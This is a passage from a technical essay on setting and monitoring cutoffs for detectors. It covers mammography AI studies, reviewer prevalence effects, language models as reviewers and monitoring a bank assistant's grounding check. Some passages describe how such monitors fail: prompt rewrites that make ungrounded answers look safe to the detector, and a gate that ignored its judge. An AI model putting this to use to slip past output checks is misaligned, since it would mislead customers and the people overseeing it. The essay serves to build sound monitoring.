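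The trial showed that a two-week check can catch a badly wrong cutoff, and that the first correction may not be enough. It was too small to show how many cancers the stricter cutoffs missed.

### When the scanner changes

Kelly and colleagues attribute part of the London shift to newer scanners. In their historical data, the AI recalled 10.9% of women scanned on the Hologic Selenia Dimensions, but 6.3% of those scanned on an older model.

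The evidence from Aberdeen is clearer, because the AI and the scanners there stayed the same while the scanners' software changed. In an earlier study, the service ran a commercial system called Mia on 55,916 past screens from 2016 to 2019. With the vendor's standard cutoff of 0.1117, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, even though its AUROC was 0.95. The vendor then used about 16,000 of the screens to set a local cutoff of 0.2938.

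A monthly plot at the new cutoff showed that Mia's recalls jumped suddenly on four scanners, at different dates. Each jump coincided with that scanner's software upgrade from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia's monthly recall rate was 8% to 13% before the upgrade and 24% to 39% after. The first readers' rate hardly changed, so the upgraded images evidently looked much the same to people.

The vendor responded by setting a separate cutoff for each software version, 0.2712 for the old and 0.4319 for the new. On screens the vendor had not used to set these cutoffs, Mia recalled 13.0% of women and flagged 277 of 303 cancers. First readers recalled 5.4% and caught 261. The new cutoffs removed most of the excess recalls, but Mia still recalled far too many women to work without human readers. The screens from the upgraded scanners included so few cancers that the vendor needed 35 extra cases to set the cutoff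 for the new version.

When the Aberdeen service ran Mia live in 2023, it paused all scanner changes during the trial. The vendor advised recalibrating beforehand, but according to de Vries and colleagues, time and governance constraints made this impossible, so the service reused cutoffs from the earlier data. Mia's recall rate at the main cutoff was 14.6%, up from 13.0%. De Vries and colleagues suggest that natural variation or another scanner upgrade before the trial may have caused the rise. It was small compared with the earlier jump, but nobody could have known that in advance.

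Such variation is common. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covered 498 machines, which is most of the machines in the UK screening programme, and found that image-processing versions, settings and doses vary between machines and over time. It didn't measure how these differences affect AI scores.

Human readers can adjust to new equipment on their own over time, but an AI with a fixed cutoff can't. When New South Wales moved from film to digital mammography, the recall rate rose by 8 per 1,000 screens, mostly because of false alarms. Farber and colleagues found that it then fell by about 3 per 1,000 each year until it was back at its earlier level.

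### One cutoff or one per device

A programme with several kinds of scanner faces all the shifts at once. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) used a commercial AI to score 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss programme on a scale from 0 to 100. They compared a single cutoff of 23 with a separate cutoff for each of three devices.

| | Siemens | GE | Philips | All |
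|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 11,773 | 5,136 | 5,764 | 22,673 |
| Cancers, including interval cancers | 74 | 21 | 35 | 130 |
| Median score of cancers found at screening | 75 | 74 | 28 | 67 |
| Flagged at a cutoff of 23 | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% | 18.6% |
| Cancers flagged at 23 | 67 | 19 | 23 | 109 |
| Device's own cutoff | 37 | 30 | 16 | |
| Flagged at its own cutoff | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% | 12.7% |
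| Cancers flagged at its own cutoff | 65 | 19 | 27 | 111 |

The single cutoff was too strict for Philips images and too lax for the others. Separate cutoffs flagged about 1,300 fewer women and two more cancers. The overall flag rate of 18.6% would not have revealed the problem, because it averaged 5.0% on Philips images with about 23% on images from the other two devices.

The AI still performed poorly on the Philips device with a cutoff set for that device. It flagged 27 of the 35 cancers, whereas human double reading had caught 33. The vendor had trained the AI mostly on images from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which Blum and colleagues suspect is the reason. They suggest that a programme may have to stop using the AI on such a device. That is reasonable advice, though with only 35 cancers, the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 90%.

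The other two cutoffs are less convincing. GE and Siemens images had similar scores, both overall and for cancers, so the difference between the cutoffs of 30 and 37 may be mostly chance. The GE cutoff was based on only 21 cancers. Blum and colleagues had too few cancers to set some aside for testing, so they chose and tested the cutoffs on the same mammograms. The results are therefore probably a little better than they would be on new mammograms.

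Each device's cutoff was chosen with Youden's index, which weighs missed cancers against false alarms in a ratio that depends on the base rate. It treats one missed cancer as equal to about 158 false alarms on the Siemens device and 244 on the GE device, only because a smaller share of the women scanned on the GE device had cancer. A programme that wants separate cutoffs should fix one ratio for both devices and apply it to each device's score distributions.

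For a bank, the equivalent of a device is anything that changes the text reaching the detector, such as a second language or a second model behind the same assistant. The Swiss results support checking each source's scores separately. They also show that splitting up the labelled bad cases quickly leaves an operator with too few in each group.

### When the AI changes

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of Transpara, a commercial AI system, on the same mammograms from 117,709 Norwegian screens done from 2009 to 2018. The system grades each screen from 1 to 10, with 10 meaning high risk.

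| | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, all cancers | 0.908 | 0.928 |
| Screens graded 10 | 11,963 (10.1%) | 12,605 (10.7%) |
| Cancers found at screening, graded 10 | 642 of 737 | 689 of 737 |
| Interval cancers, graded 10 | 90 of 200 | 89 of 200 |
| Readers' past false alarms, graded 10 | 774 of 3,071 | 963 of 3,071 |

The new version was better on the whole. A programme that acted on every grade of 10 would have flagged 642 more screens and 46 more cancers, or about 13 extra false alarms for each extra cancer. That would be worthwhile at almost any ratio of false alarms to cancers that a screening programme might accept.

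But the improvement came entirely from cancers that human readers had already found. Programmes most need help with interval cancers, and the number of those graded 10 fell by one. The new version also gave its top grade to more of the women whom readers had recalled needlessly. Its grades may now match the readers' judgements more closely, in which case it would add less as a second opinion than its AUROC suggests.

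A monitor that tracked only the flag rate would have shown a rise from 10.1% to 10.7% and probably not triggered an alert. But 116 of the 937 cancers crossed the line between scores of 9 and 10, with the new version raising 81 to the top score and lowering 35 from it. Larsen and colleagues were surprised that an improved version gave lower scores to some cancers that readers had found, including three that both readers had considered at least moderately suspicious.

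Screening programmes can compare two versions of an AI on old mammograms with known outcomes before an upgrade goes live. *Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography* describes a UK study that did this with cases from an external quality-assurance scheme, which readers already use to test themselves. Those cases include a far higher proportion of cancers than ordinary screening does, so they are suitable for comparing two versions but not for estimating either version's precision in ordinary screening.

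### What a silent trial can find

A silent trial tests the whole installation as well as the cutoff. South Birmingham's screening service ran Mia silently alongside its readers for eight months. The readers' recalls led to 78 cancer diagnoses, and Mia had not flagged 20 of those women. Its hit rate was 74%, with an interval from 63% to 84%, well below the 91% from Aberdeen's historical data. Mia also flagged 604 women whom the readers had passed. The service recalled six of them and found two cancers.

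The comparison favours the readers because they had found nearly all the cancers in it. Any cancer that both they and Mia missed will appear only later, as an interval cancer or at the next screen. A silent trial of a grounding check avoids this weakness if the operator labels a random sample of all answers.

In Aberdeen's live trial, some women's mammograms never received an AI score, so these women could not benefit from a well-chosen cutoff. The images of 4,992 women, 29% of those eligible, never reached the AI because old software ended the mammographer's session after 30 minutes without activity. Mia also did not process another 1,260 examinations that fell outside its intended use.

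In that trial, every woman had the usual double reading first. If the readers passed her but Mia flagged her, two or three senior readers reviewed her case. They reviewed 1,345 cases, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers that routine reading had missed. A stricter cutoff would have led to only 896 reviews and 45 recalls, but would have missed one of the 11 cancers.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens after a flag. Most of the reviews took less than 30 seconds, so 449 of them took the panel roughly four hours. If each flag had led straight to a recall, the same cutoff would have sent 449 more women to a clinic. Likewise, a bank whose staff check flagged answers can use a much lower cutoff than one whose system blocks them automatically.

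### Where a grounding check differs

Labels arrive far sooner for answers than for mammograms. Kelly and colleagues needed 39 months of records to count the AI's misses, whereas a labeller can compare an answer with its source the same day. Bad cases are also more common. If 10% of answers are ungrounded, 3,678 random answers include about 370 ungrounded ones, compared with the 30 or fewer cancers among the same number of women in London. (A biopsy is better evidence than a labeller's opinion, though.)

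The bank therefore doesn't need to set its cutoff by its flag rate as the London services did, and doing so would be riskier for the bank. At a base rate near 1%, almost every recall is a false alarm, so the recall rate mainly measures false alarms. If the cancer rate in London had doubled, the AI's recall rate at its historical error rates would have risen only from about 6.6% to 7.3%. But if the share of ungrounded answers doubles from 10% to 20%, the invented detector's flag rate rises from 23% to 30%. A fixed limit on flags would then force the bank to move the cutoff to flag fewer answers, just when more are ungrounded.

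Screening services can also compare the AI with human readings at no extra cost, because two people already read every mammogram. Nobody routinely reads a chatbot's answers before customers see them, so the bank has to pay for every label. The bank also has no national standard to meet, so it must set its own limits based on its own costs.

The harder difference is that conditions change faster for a bank's assistant than for a screening programme. Screening programmes invite women by age, at fixed intervals, and buy scanners that last for years. Aberdeen could keep its equipment unchanged for seven months. A bank can perhaps keep the same model version for that long, but it can't stop customers from asking about a new card, and it may want a better model much sooner. London's cutoffs came from data about seven years old, but an assistant's cutoffs may be out of date after one release.

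Developers can also change a system in response to its detector, whereas tumours can't respond to screening. Suppose an engineer rewrites the assistant's prompt until the system blocks fewer answers. Some of the drop will come from better-grounded answers, and some from ungrounded answers worded so that the detector scores them as safe. Both lower the flag rate, so the engineer needs fresh labels to distinguish them.

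## How rarity affects the people who review flagged cases

Fresh labels come from people, whose judgements can shift just as a detector's scores can. People tend to miss a larger share of bad cases when those cases are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. This effect matters for a grounding check because the detector's cutoff determines what share of the answers in a review queue are bad. The operator may then use the reviewers' verdicts as labels to set the next cutoff.

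### A moved criterion or worse discrimination

A reviewer also has a cutoff, which is the amount of evidence they need before they call an answer ungrounded. Psychologists call it the criterion. A reviewer who starts to miss more ungrounded answers may have raised the criterion or become worse at telling good answers from bad ones. The hit rate alone can't distinguish the two, but the false-alarm rate helps.

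Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of ungrounded answers and wrongly marks 10% of grounded ones. If the hit rate then falls to 70% and the false-alarm rate to 2%, the reviewer has raised the criterion. If the hit rate falls to 70% and the false-alarm rate stays at 10%, the reviewer is discriminating less well. With the usual two normal curves of equal width, the hit rate *H* and the false-alarm rate *F* give both quantities:

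$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

Here *z* converts a share into the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area below it. The criterion *c* is 0 when the reviewer's miss rate equals the false-alarm rate, and positive when the reviewer leans towards passing answers. In the first case, d-prime stays at 2.6 and *c* rises from 0 to 0.76. In the second, d-prime falls to 1.8. New instructions or a different mix of cases might correct a shifted criterion, but a reviewer who has trouble telling good answers from bad ones probably needs more time, training or better access to the sources.

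### Rare targets in the laboratory and the clinic

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues ran the best-known experiment in 2005, using a simulated baggage search. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when 1% did.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether this happens to experts at work. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms with known outcomes, half showing cancer, to a Boston hospital's ordinary screening work. This raised the share of cancers among the cases the 14 radiologists read from about 0.3% to only 1%, and none of them reported recognising an added case. Nine months after the last one, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single laboratory session, where half the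 cases were cancers.

The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, though that difference could be chance. These rates put *c* at 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, so the radiologists needed more evidence to call a case positive in the clinic. D-prime was also lower in the clinic, at 1.4 against 1.8, but the clinic sample had only 50 cancers and 50 healthy cases, so a gap of that size could easily be chance.

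An earlier laboratory study by David Gur and colleagues (2003) varied the prevalence of disease and found no change in the area under the readers' ROC curves. This result is compatible with a shift in the readers' criterion, because the area doesn't depend on the criterion. A reader could miss many more cancers at low prevalence and still have the same area. According to Evans and colleagues, Gur's group reanalysed the data in 2008 and found that readers' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence as you would expect if the criterion had moved.

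The two studies are therefore compatible if rarity mostly moves the criterion. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a study of skin-lesion images, describes the effect as largely but not entirely a criterion shift. People also stop searching sooner when targets are rare. A reviewer who stops early might check only the first three sentences of a five-sentence answer against the fee schedule, which would lower discrimination.

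Feedback also affects how people respond to rarity. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people learned after each case whether they had been right. When targets were rare, the feedback mostly confirmed that nothing was there, and people became reluctant to report anything. Without feedback, this reluctance disappeared in recent experiments on road hazards and blood cells. In some classification tasks it reversed, and people began to count milder cases as targets. A bank's labellers rarely find out whether they were right, so rarity won't necessarily make them too lenient.

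### A limit on recalls

Limits on recalls can also move a reader's criterion. Screening programmes limit how many women they recall, and Mohd Norsuddin, Mello-Thoms and colleagues (2019) tested how such limits affect readers in *Radiologists’ Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*. Five experienced radiologists read the same 200 cases, including 20 cancers, three times, at least two months apart. They could recall any number of women the first time, at most 30 the second time and at most 20 the third. The hit rates, false-alarm rates and AUROCs in the table are medians for the five readers, and d-prime and *c* are calculated from the median hit and false-alarm rates.

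| Recall limit | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Reported AUROC | d-prime | Criterion *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 19% | 0.84 | 1.7 | 0.02 |
| 15% | 65% | 8% | 0.79 | 1.8 | 0.51 |
| 10% | 55% | 5% | 0.75 | 1.8 | 0.76 |

Mohd Norsuddin and colleagues conclude from the fall in AUROC that the limits made the radiologists perform worse. But d-prime hardly changed, so the radiologists seem to have discriminated as well as before but demanded more evidence. The AUROC probably fell because readers rated their confidence only for women they recalled. All the other cases were tied at the bottom of the ranking, and a stricter limit created more ties. If the only information is whether the reader recalled each woman, the AUROC is the average of the hit rate and one minus the false-alarm rate. For the 10% limit, that is (0.55 + 0.95)/2 = 0.75, which matches the reported figure.

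Compared with free recall, the strictest limit led to five more missed cancers and about 25 fewer false alarms. That trade was worthwhile only if a missed cancer was less than about five times as bad as a false alarm, and no screening programme would accept that ratio. A manager who tells reviewers to reject no more than a tenth of the queue can expect a similar result.

With no limit, the study's radiologists recalled between 18.5% and 34% of cases. The researchers suggest that readers recall more freely when no real patient is affected, which could also explain some of the difference between the Boston clinic and laboratory. However, *The "laboratory" effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008) found that radiologists performed better in the clinic than in the laboratory, so a laboratory doesn't generally make readers more accurate.

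### What reviewers see in the queue

People who review only flagged answers see the check's precision, not the base rate of the traffic. With the invented detector and a 10% base rate, 37% of flagged answers are ungrounded at a cutoff of 1.0, and 71% at a cutoff of 2.0. If the base rate falls to 2% and the cutoff stays at 1.0, only 10% are ungrounded. Raising the cutoff to 1.85, the best value for the new base rate, brings that share back up to 26%. An operator who moves the cutoff to reduce the harm from errors therefore also changes how often reviewers expect a flagged answer to be ungrounded.

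Reviewers can miss more ungrounded answers than the detector does. With 10,000 answers and a cutoff of 1.0, the detector misses 159 ungrounded answers and sends the other 841 to the review queue. Reviewers with a hit rate of 90% would release 84 of those 841 to customers, and reviewers with a hit rate of 70% would release 252.

Very high precision may cause the opposite problem. Schneier (2010), in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, quotes a study of simulated baggage search in which 98% of bags contained a target, and people raised more false alarms. Reviewers who see almost only bad answers may likewise confirm flags on good ones. The measured precision would then be too high, and the operator would have less reason to question the cutoff.

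A queue with many bad answers can still contain kinds of error that reviewers rarely see. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a bank's reviewers might catch nearly every wrong fee but miss a rarer error, such as an invented cancellation right.

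All of these experiments used images, and checking an answer against a fee schedule is a different task. The results are a good reason to measure reviewers' error rates at different levels of precision, but they can't be used to predict how far a particular team's criterion will move. If the effect carries over, labellers who check random samples of traffic are more exposed to it than queue reviewers, because the labellers see ungrounded answers at the raw base rate of 10% or 2%.

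### From shifted labels to the next cutoff

Suppose the bank labels 10,000 random answers in January and another 10,000 in June, and that 1,000 in each batch are ungrounded. Assume for now that the labellers never mark a grounded answer as ungrounded. In January they catch 90% of the ungrounded answers, so the measured base rate is 9%. By June they catch only 70%, so the measured base rate falls to 7%.

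An operator who trusts these figures and uses a cost ratio of 9 would raise the invented detector's cutoff from 1.06 to 1.19. This does little harm, because the June cutoff costs only 3% more than the best one. The false trend may do more harm. If the bank bought a new model in April, the operator will probably credit it with an improvement that never happened.

The trend looks stronger if the labellers also make false alarms. The measured base rate is then

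$$b_{\text{measured}} = bH + (1-b)F$$

where *H* and *F* are the labellers' own rates. If they start with a false-alarm rate of 10% and only their criterion moves, that rate falls to about 2% as their hit rate falls to 70%. The measured base rate drops from 18% to 9%, so ungrounded answers seem to have halved. The June figure is actually closer to the truth, because the labellers' misses and false alarms now nearly cancel out. An operator who has measured *H* and *F* can correct for both, but the rates have to come from the same period as the labels.

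Shifted labels can also make the detector look better than it is, because the detector may miss the same subtle errors that labellers overlook. If the labellers overlook half of the 159 ungrounded answers that the detector missed and a quarter of the 841 that it caught, the detector's measured hit rate is 89% instead of 84%.

This loop probably won't run out of control. If the labels come from the review queue, a higher cutoff raises the queue's precision, which should make reviewers more willing to report problems again. If they come from random samples, the cutoff doesn't affect what labellers see.

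Evans and colleagues point out that it is usually sensible to demand more evidence for rare events, and under the cost rule, anyone deciding whether to block an answer should do the same. But a label should record only whether the sources support the answer. If labellers demand more evidence because ungrounded answers are rare, and the operator then raises the cutoff because few answers are labelled ungrounded, they have adjusted for rarity twice.

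### Alarm fatigue and user-set cutoffs

People also stop responding to alarms that are usually false. This is called alarm fatigue, and it differs from the prevalence effect, which occurs even without an alarm. Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, summarise earlier experiments in which low precision made people respond to alarms more slowly and less often. In a queue where only 10% of flags are right, both effects make reviewers more likely to release answers after a quick glance.

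One possible solution is to let the people who deal with the alarms set the cutoff. Botzer and colleagues tried this with 72 engineering students in a simulated factory. A warning system marked each product as faulty or intact, and students could reset its cutoff after every ten products. They knew the share of faulty products (15% or 85%) and the penalty for each type of error. One penalty was 50 points and the other 120, and the two changed places between batches.

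Students moved the cutoff in the right direction but not far enough. When the costs were swapped, the logarithm of the required likelihood ratio should have moved by about 1.7, but their settings moved it by less than 0.5. Students who saw how likely a product was to be faulty after a warning and how likely it was to be intact without one lost an average of 8.7 points per product, compared with 11.8 for students who saw no such figures. A third group saw the system's hit and false-alarm rates and lost 9.9, which wasn't reliably different from either of the others.

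The first group adjusted well to the share of faulty products but still largely ignored the costs. Many students described aiming for about 95% confidence in one kind of decision and 85% in the other. A bank should therefore show its operators the check's precision and the share of passed answers that are ungrounded. It should let them edit the cost ratio and have software calculate the cutoff. Setting the ratio requires their judgement, but the students' results suggest that people are bad at turning it into a cutoff by eye.

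### Seeded cases, feedback and second readers

The effects of rarity are hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only short bursts of cases with common targets and feedback helped people find more of the rare targets. These bursts also increased false alarms, as expected if they shifted people's criterion toward reporting a target. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports a related test on newly trained airport screeners, in which the improvement from a set of bags with many threats lasted into the next set, where threats were rare again.

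Scattering known cases through the work may be more practical. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a letter T among shapes like an L. A T appeared in 10% of the 250 ordinary trials. Adding 50 trials with a known T, each followed by feedback, raised the hit rate on the ordinary trials and left false alarms below 2.2%. A block of 50 trials in the middle of the task, half with a T, worked about as well.

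In the paper's later experiments, the benefit seemed to come from making targets more common, and little of it from feedback. When students looked for two different letters, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared among the known cases. A bank that adds only known cases of wrong fees to its review queue may therefore not help its reviewers catch invented conditions.

If the base rate falls to 2% and the cutoff stays at 1.0, the queue holds 1,723 answers, of which 168 are ungrounded. Seeding the queue with 350 answers known to be ungrounded raises their share to 25%, the same as in Becker's experiment with scattered cases, but gives reviewers 20% more work. Raising the cutoff to 1.85 achieves a similar share with far less reading, so seeding makes most sense when the operator has a separate reason to keep the queue broad.

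Even a small number of seeded cases can measure reviewers' error rates. If reviewers catch 35 of 50 seeded ungrounded answers, their hit rate is between 55% and 82%. Measuring false alarms also requires seeded good answers. Airports already test screeners this way. They project images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, tell the screener after each detection that the image was fake, and track each screener's monthly score. A bank would have to keep seeded answers away from customers and out of its measured base rate.

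Telling reviewers the result of every case can make them miss more bad answers, because they learn how rare bad answers are. Limiting feedback to seeded cases avoids this. Some laboratory studies have reduced misses by falsely telling people that they had overlooked targets. Reviewers who discovered the deception would have good reason to distrust later feedback, and those who didn't might learn the wrong definition of an ungrounded answer.

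Becker and colleagues cite one study finding that double reading, where two people review each case, reduces the prevalence effect and another finding that it doesn't. Two reviewers who each miss 30% of bad answers would together miss 9% if their errors were independent. But they work from the same queue and expect the same things, so their errors are probably correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, they would together miss about 20%. Still, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting known cases gave no better sensitivity than having two people screen each image.

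For labelling, the operator can also avoid planting cases by giving labellers batches with a constant mix, for example 30% ungrounded according to the detector's estimates. The operator oversamples high-scoring answers to reach that mix, then reweights the results to correct for this. If the mix stays roughly the same from month to month, rarity is less likely to shift the labellers' criterion.

### Language models as reviewers

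A bank might replace some of its reviewers with language models, whose decision criterion can shift too. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check restaurant recommendations against a customer's stated requirements. Half of the recommendations broke one requirement, and the review excerpts shown to the models always included the evidence. The researchers varied only the account of how the assistant had reached each recommendation. Some had no account, and others had a detailed one that claimed every requirement had been verified.

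With longer accounts, the models still rejected at least 99% of bad recommendations, but their false-alarm rate, the share of correct recommendations they rejected, rose from 39% to 60%. D-prime rose from 2.4 to 2.7, though these estimates are imprecise because there were so few misses. *c* fell from −0.94 to −1.58, which means the models became more biased toward rejecting. Three open-weight models accounted for most of the increase in false alarms. The worst of them, Qwen3-Next-80B, rejected 58% of correct recommendations without an account and 96% with the most elaborate one. Two Claude Opus models changed little.

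Those figures are for excerpts that didn't name the restaurant they described. Adding the name reduced false alarms considerably, but false alarms still rose with longer accounts in the three susceptible models. A bank that uses a model to review answers should therefore label each passage with the product it describes and leave out the assistant's claims that it checked its work.

Assuming half of the recommendations are bad, Chen and colleagues calculate that the detailed account is worth including only if a miss is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If 10% were bad and the error rates stayed the same, the account would prevent about 1.4 misses and cause 189 more false alarms per 1,000 cases, so a miss would have to be about 135 times as bad as a false alarm.

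The share of bad recommendations never changed, so this isn't a prevalence effect. A model that judges each answer in a separate call has no access to earlier answers, so it can't learn from them that bad ones are rare. It might still change its criterion if the prompt stated the base rate or presented many answers together, but this experiment didn't test either case.

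## Monitoring a live check and resetting its cutoff

Suppose the bank's assistant writes 10,000 answers a week and blocks those with a risk score of 1.0 or more. The base rate, the detector's scores and the labellers' standards can all change without warning, so the bank needs to find out what has changed before anyone touches the cutoff. A weekly routine could look like this:

1. Log every answer with its score, the versions of the software involved and the action taken.
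2. Compare the flag rate and the score histogram with earlier weeks, separately for each type of question.
3. Label a random sample of passed answers and a random sample of flagged ones.
4. Estimate the base rate from those labels.
5. Decide whether a new cutoff would save enough to justify the change.
6. Try the new cutoff silently, without acting on it.
7. Record the change, the reason for it and the old settings, so that anyone on the team can restore them.

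Logging and charting are cheap. Labels cost money, and most of the hard decisions are about how to use them.

### Keeping a useful log

The log should hold the raw score as well as the decision to pass or block, so that the operator can work out what would have passed at any other cutoff. It should also record the versions of the detector, the answering model, the prompt and the document collection. Without them, an operator could mistake a model swap for a change in what customers ask. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compared six models for deciding when an assistant should step in. The cutoff that kept false alarms at 2% differed more than threefold between them, and one model lost 28 points of F1 when it ran at another's cutoff.

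Logs also have to be kept long enough to reanalyse. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study of monitoring for chest X-ray software, the platform kept raw data for only 30 days. The researchers extracted one site's data after that period and couldn't reanalyse it.

The simplest number to watch is how many answers reach the check. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 radiology algorithms. A weekly email of run counts showed that two of them had dropped to zero runs, in one case because someone had changed the text description that routed scans to the algorithm. If a new version of the bank's app skipped the grounding check, flags would also drop to zero, and a careless reader might think the answers had improved.

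A check can also run without its scores having any effect. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food orders. Its built-in judge flagged a suspected bug in 125 of 220 test conversations, but the gate meant to stop bad releases failed none of them. The developers had connected the gate only to crashes and a few fixed rules, so changing the cutoff could not have helped. The bank can guard against this by sending a few known ungrounded answers through the live system each week and confirming that it blocks them.

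### Complaints and other selective labels

Complaints are a poor guide to the cutoff, although they cost nothing to collect. As in document filtering, they never cover the good answers that the system withholds. Customers also overlook most wrong fees. Suppose customers notice one in five of the 159 ungrounded answers that pass each week, and a quarter of those who notice complain. The bank would then receive about eight complaints a week. At a cutoff of 1.5, 309 ungrounded answers would pass and the bank would receive about 15 complaints, but that difference could be chance if the bank compares only two weeks. Nearly everyone notices an irrelevant answer, so complaints can also make irrelevance look like the bigger problem even when wrong fees do more harm.

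Statisticians call data like this selective labels, because an earlier decision determines which cases get a label. A lender, for example, learns whether someone repays only if it lent to them. If bank staff review only flagged answers, they learn about false alarms but not misses. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) studies a similar setting, in which the system receives the true label only when it declines to predict.

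The bank has an advantage over the lender. A labeller can compare a blocked answer with its passages even though no customer ever read it, so the bank can label both groups as long as it keeps the text of blocked answers. The base rate is then

$$b = \text{flag rate} \times \text{precision} + \text{pass rate} \times \text{share of passed answers that are ungrounded}$$

If staff already review every flagged answer, the extra labels should all go to passed answers. Suppose reviewers find 841 ungrounded answers among the 2,269 flagged, and labellers find two among 100 passed answers drawn at random. The base rate is then between 9% and 14%. A random sample of 100 from all traffic, with ten ungrounded, would put the base rate between 5% and 18%. The narrower range depends on the reviewers' verdicts being right.

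### Letting some flagged answers through

Labels don't show what customers do when they are told a wrong fee, or how many phone the call centre after a refusal. The bank has to let some flagged answers through to learn this and improve its estimate of the cost ratio. AWS's report-only setting, NONE, lets all of them through. In the running example, a week in this mode raises the cost of errors from 2,856 to 9,000, which may be acceptable in a trial with staff but not with customers.

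A smaller experiment leaves a random 2% of answers unblocked. About 45 flagged answers then reach customers each week, and 17 of them are ungrounded. After subtracting the benefit of releasing the good answers, the net harm is equivalent to about 123 false alarms a week. Releasing only answers with scores between 1.0 and 1.5 would do less harm per answer, equivalent to about 0.5 false alarms on average, compared with 2.7 for flagged answers in general.

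Those averages don't help the 17 customers who receive a wrong answer that the bank's software had marked as doubtful. The bank should exclude questions where an error could cause a serious loss, have someone check the released answers the same day, and send corrections. If it can't do that, it should skip the experiment and rely on labels and interviews.

### Estimating the base rate from the flag rate

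Labels are scarce, but every answer has a flag or a pass. The flag rate *q* depends on the base rate in the same way as the labellers' measured base rate did:

$$q = bH + (1-b)F$$

Here *H* and *F* are the check's own hit and false-alarm rates. Solving for *b* gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

$$b = \frac{q - F}{H - F}$$

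At a cutoff of 1.0, the invented detector has a hit rate of 84.1% and a false-alarm rate of 15.9%. If the flag rate falls from 22.7% to 17.2%, the formula implies that the base rate has fallen from 10% to 2%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for language models that grade answers, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval.

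The estimate is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If that rate were 16.9% instead of 15.9%, the same flag rate would imply a base rate of only 0.5%. A rise of 0.04 in the average score of grounded answers would be enough to cause that difference. Even without any shift, the false-alarm rate has a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points, given 1,800 good answers in the calibration sample. Together with chance variation in a week's flags, that gives a margin of about 2.7 points on an estimated base rate of 2%. Labelling 300 random answers would give a narrower interval, from 0.7% to 4.3% if six were ungrounded.

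The estimate is sensitive because any error in the numerator is divided by *H* − *F*. This difference is 0.68 here but would be only about 0.27 for a detector with a d-prime of 0.7 and its cutoff midway between the two averages. Fiedler (2026) points out in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the variance therefore grows with the inverse square of the difference.

Fiedler also tested reusing a judge's error rates from one model's answers to evaluate another model. On biology questions, *H* − *F* for the judge Gemma 4 31B was 0.18 on one model's answers and 0.53 on the other's. Reusing error rates can even lead an evaluator to conclude confidently that the better model is worse. A bank that changes its answering model therefore needs new labels before it can use the formula again.

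The formula can also return impossible values. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to a judge that checked whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the judge's specificity was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. The failure was more extreme for the ordering agent's gate, which flagged none of the 100 conversations in one batch, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. With a flag rate of zero, the formula can't give a positive base rate.

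Fiedler found that another estimator, PPI++, held up better as judges got worse. It starts from the share of bad answers in a fresh labelled sample and uses the flags only to correct for a sample that is unrepresentative by chance. Suppose 12% of the answers in a random sample of 300 are ungrounded, and the check flagged 25% of the sample but flags 22.7% of all traffic. The sample seems to contain slightly too many suspicious answers, so the estimate should be lowered. For the invented detector, the best correction subtracts about a third of the 2.3-point gap, which gives 11.2%. Using the flags makes the 300 labels about as informative as 390. This gain is modest, but the method doesn't require the old error rates to have stayed the same.

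### Black-box shift estimation

The Rogan–Gladen formula is the two-group case of a more general method. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, call it black-box shift estimation. An operator might sort answers into good, ungrounded and irrelevant, while the system passes them, flags them for grounding or flags them for relevance. Labelled data give a table *C* of how often each kind of answer leads to each outcome. If **q** lists the shares of the outcomes in new traffic and **b** lists the unknown shares of the three kinds, then

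$$\mathbf{q} = C\mathbf{b}, \qquad \mathbf{b} = C^{-1}\mathbf{q}$$

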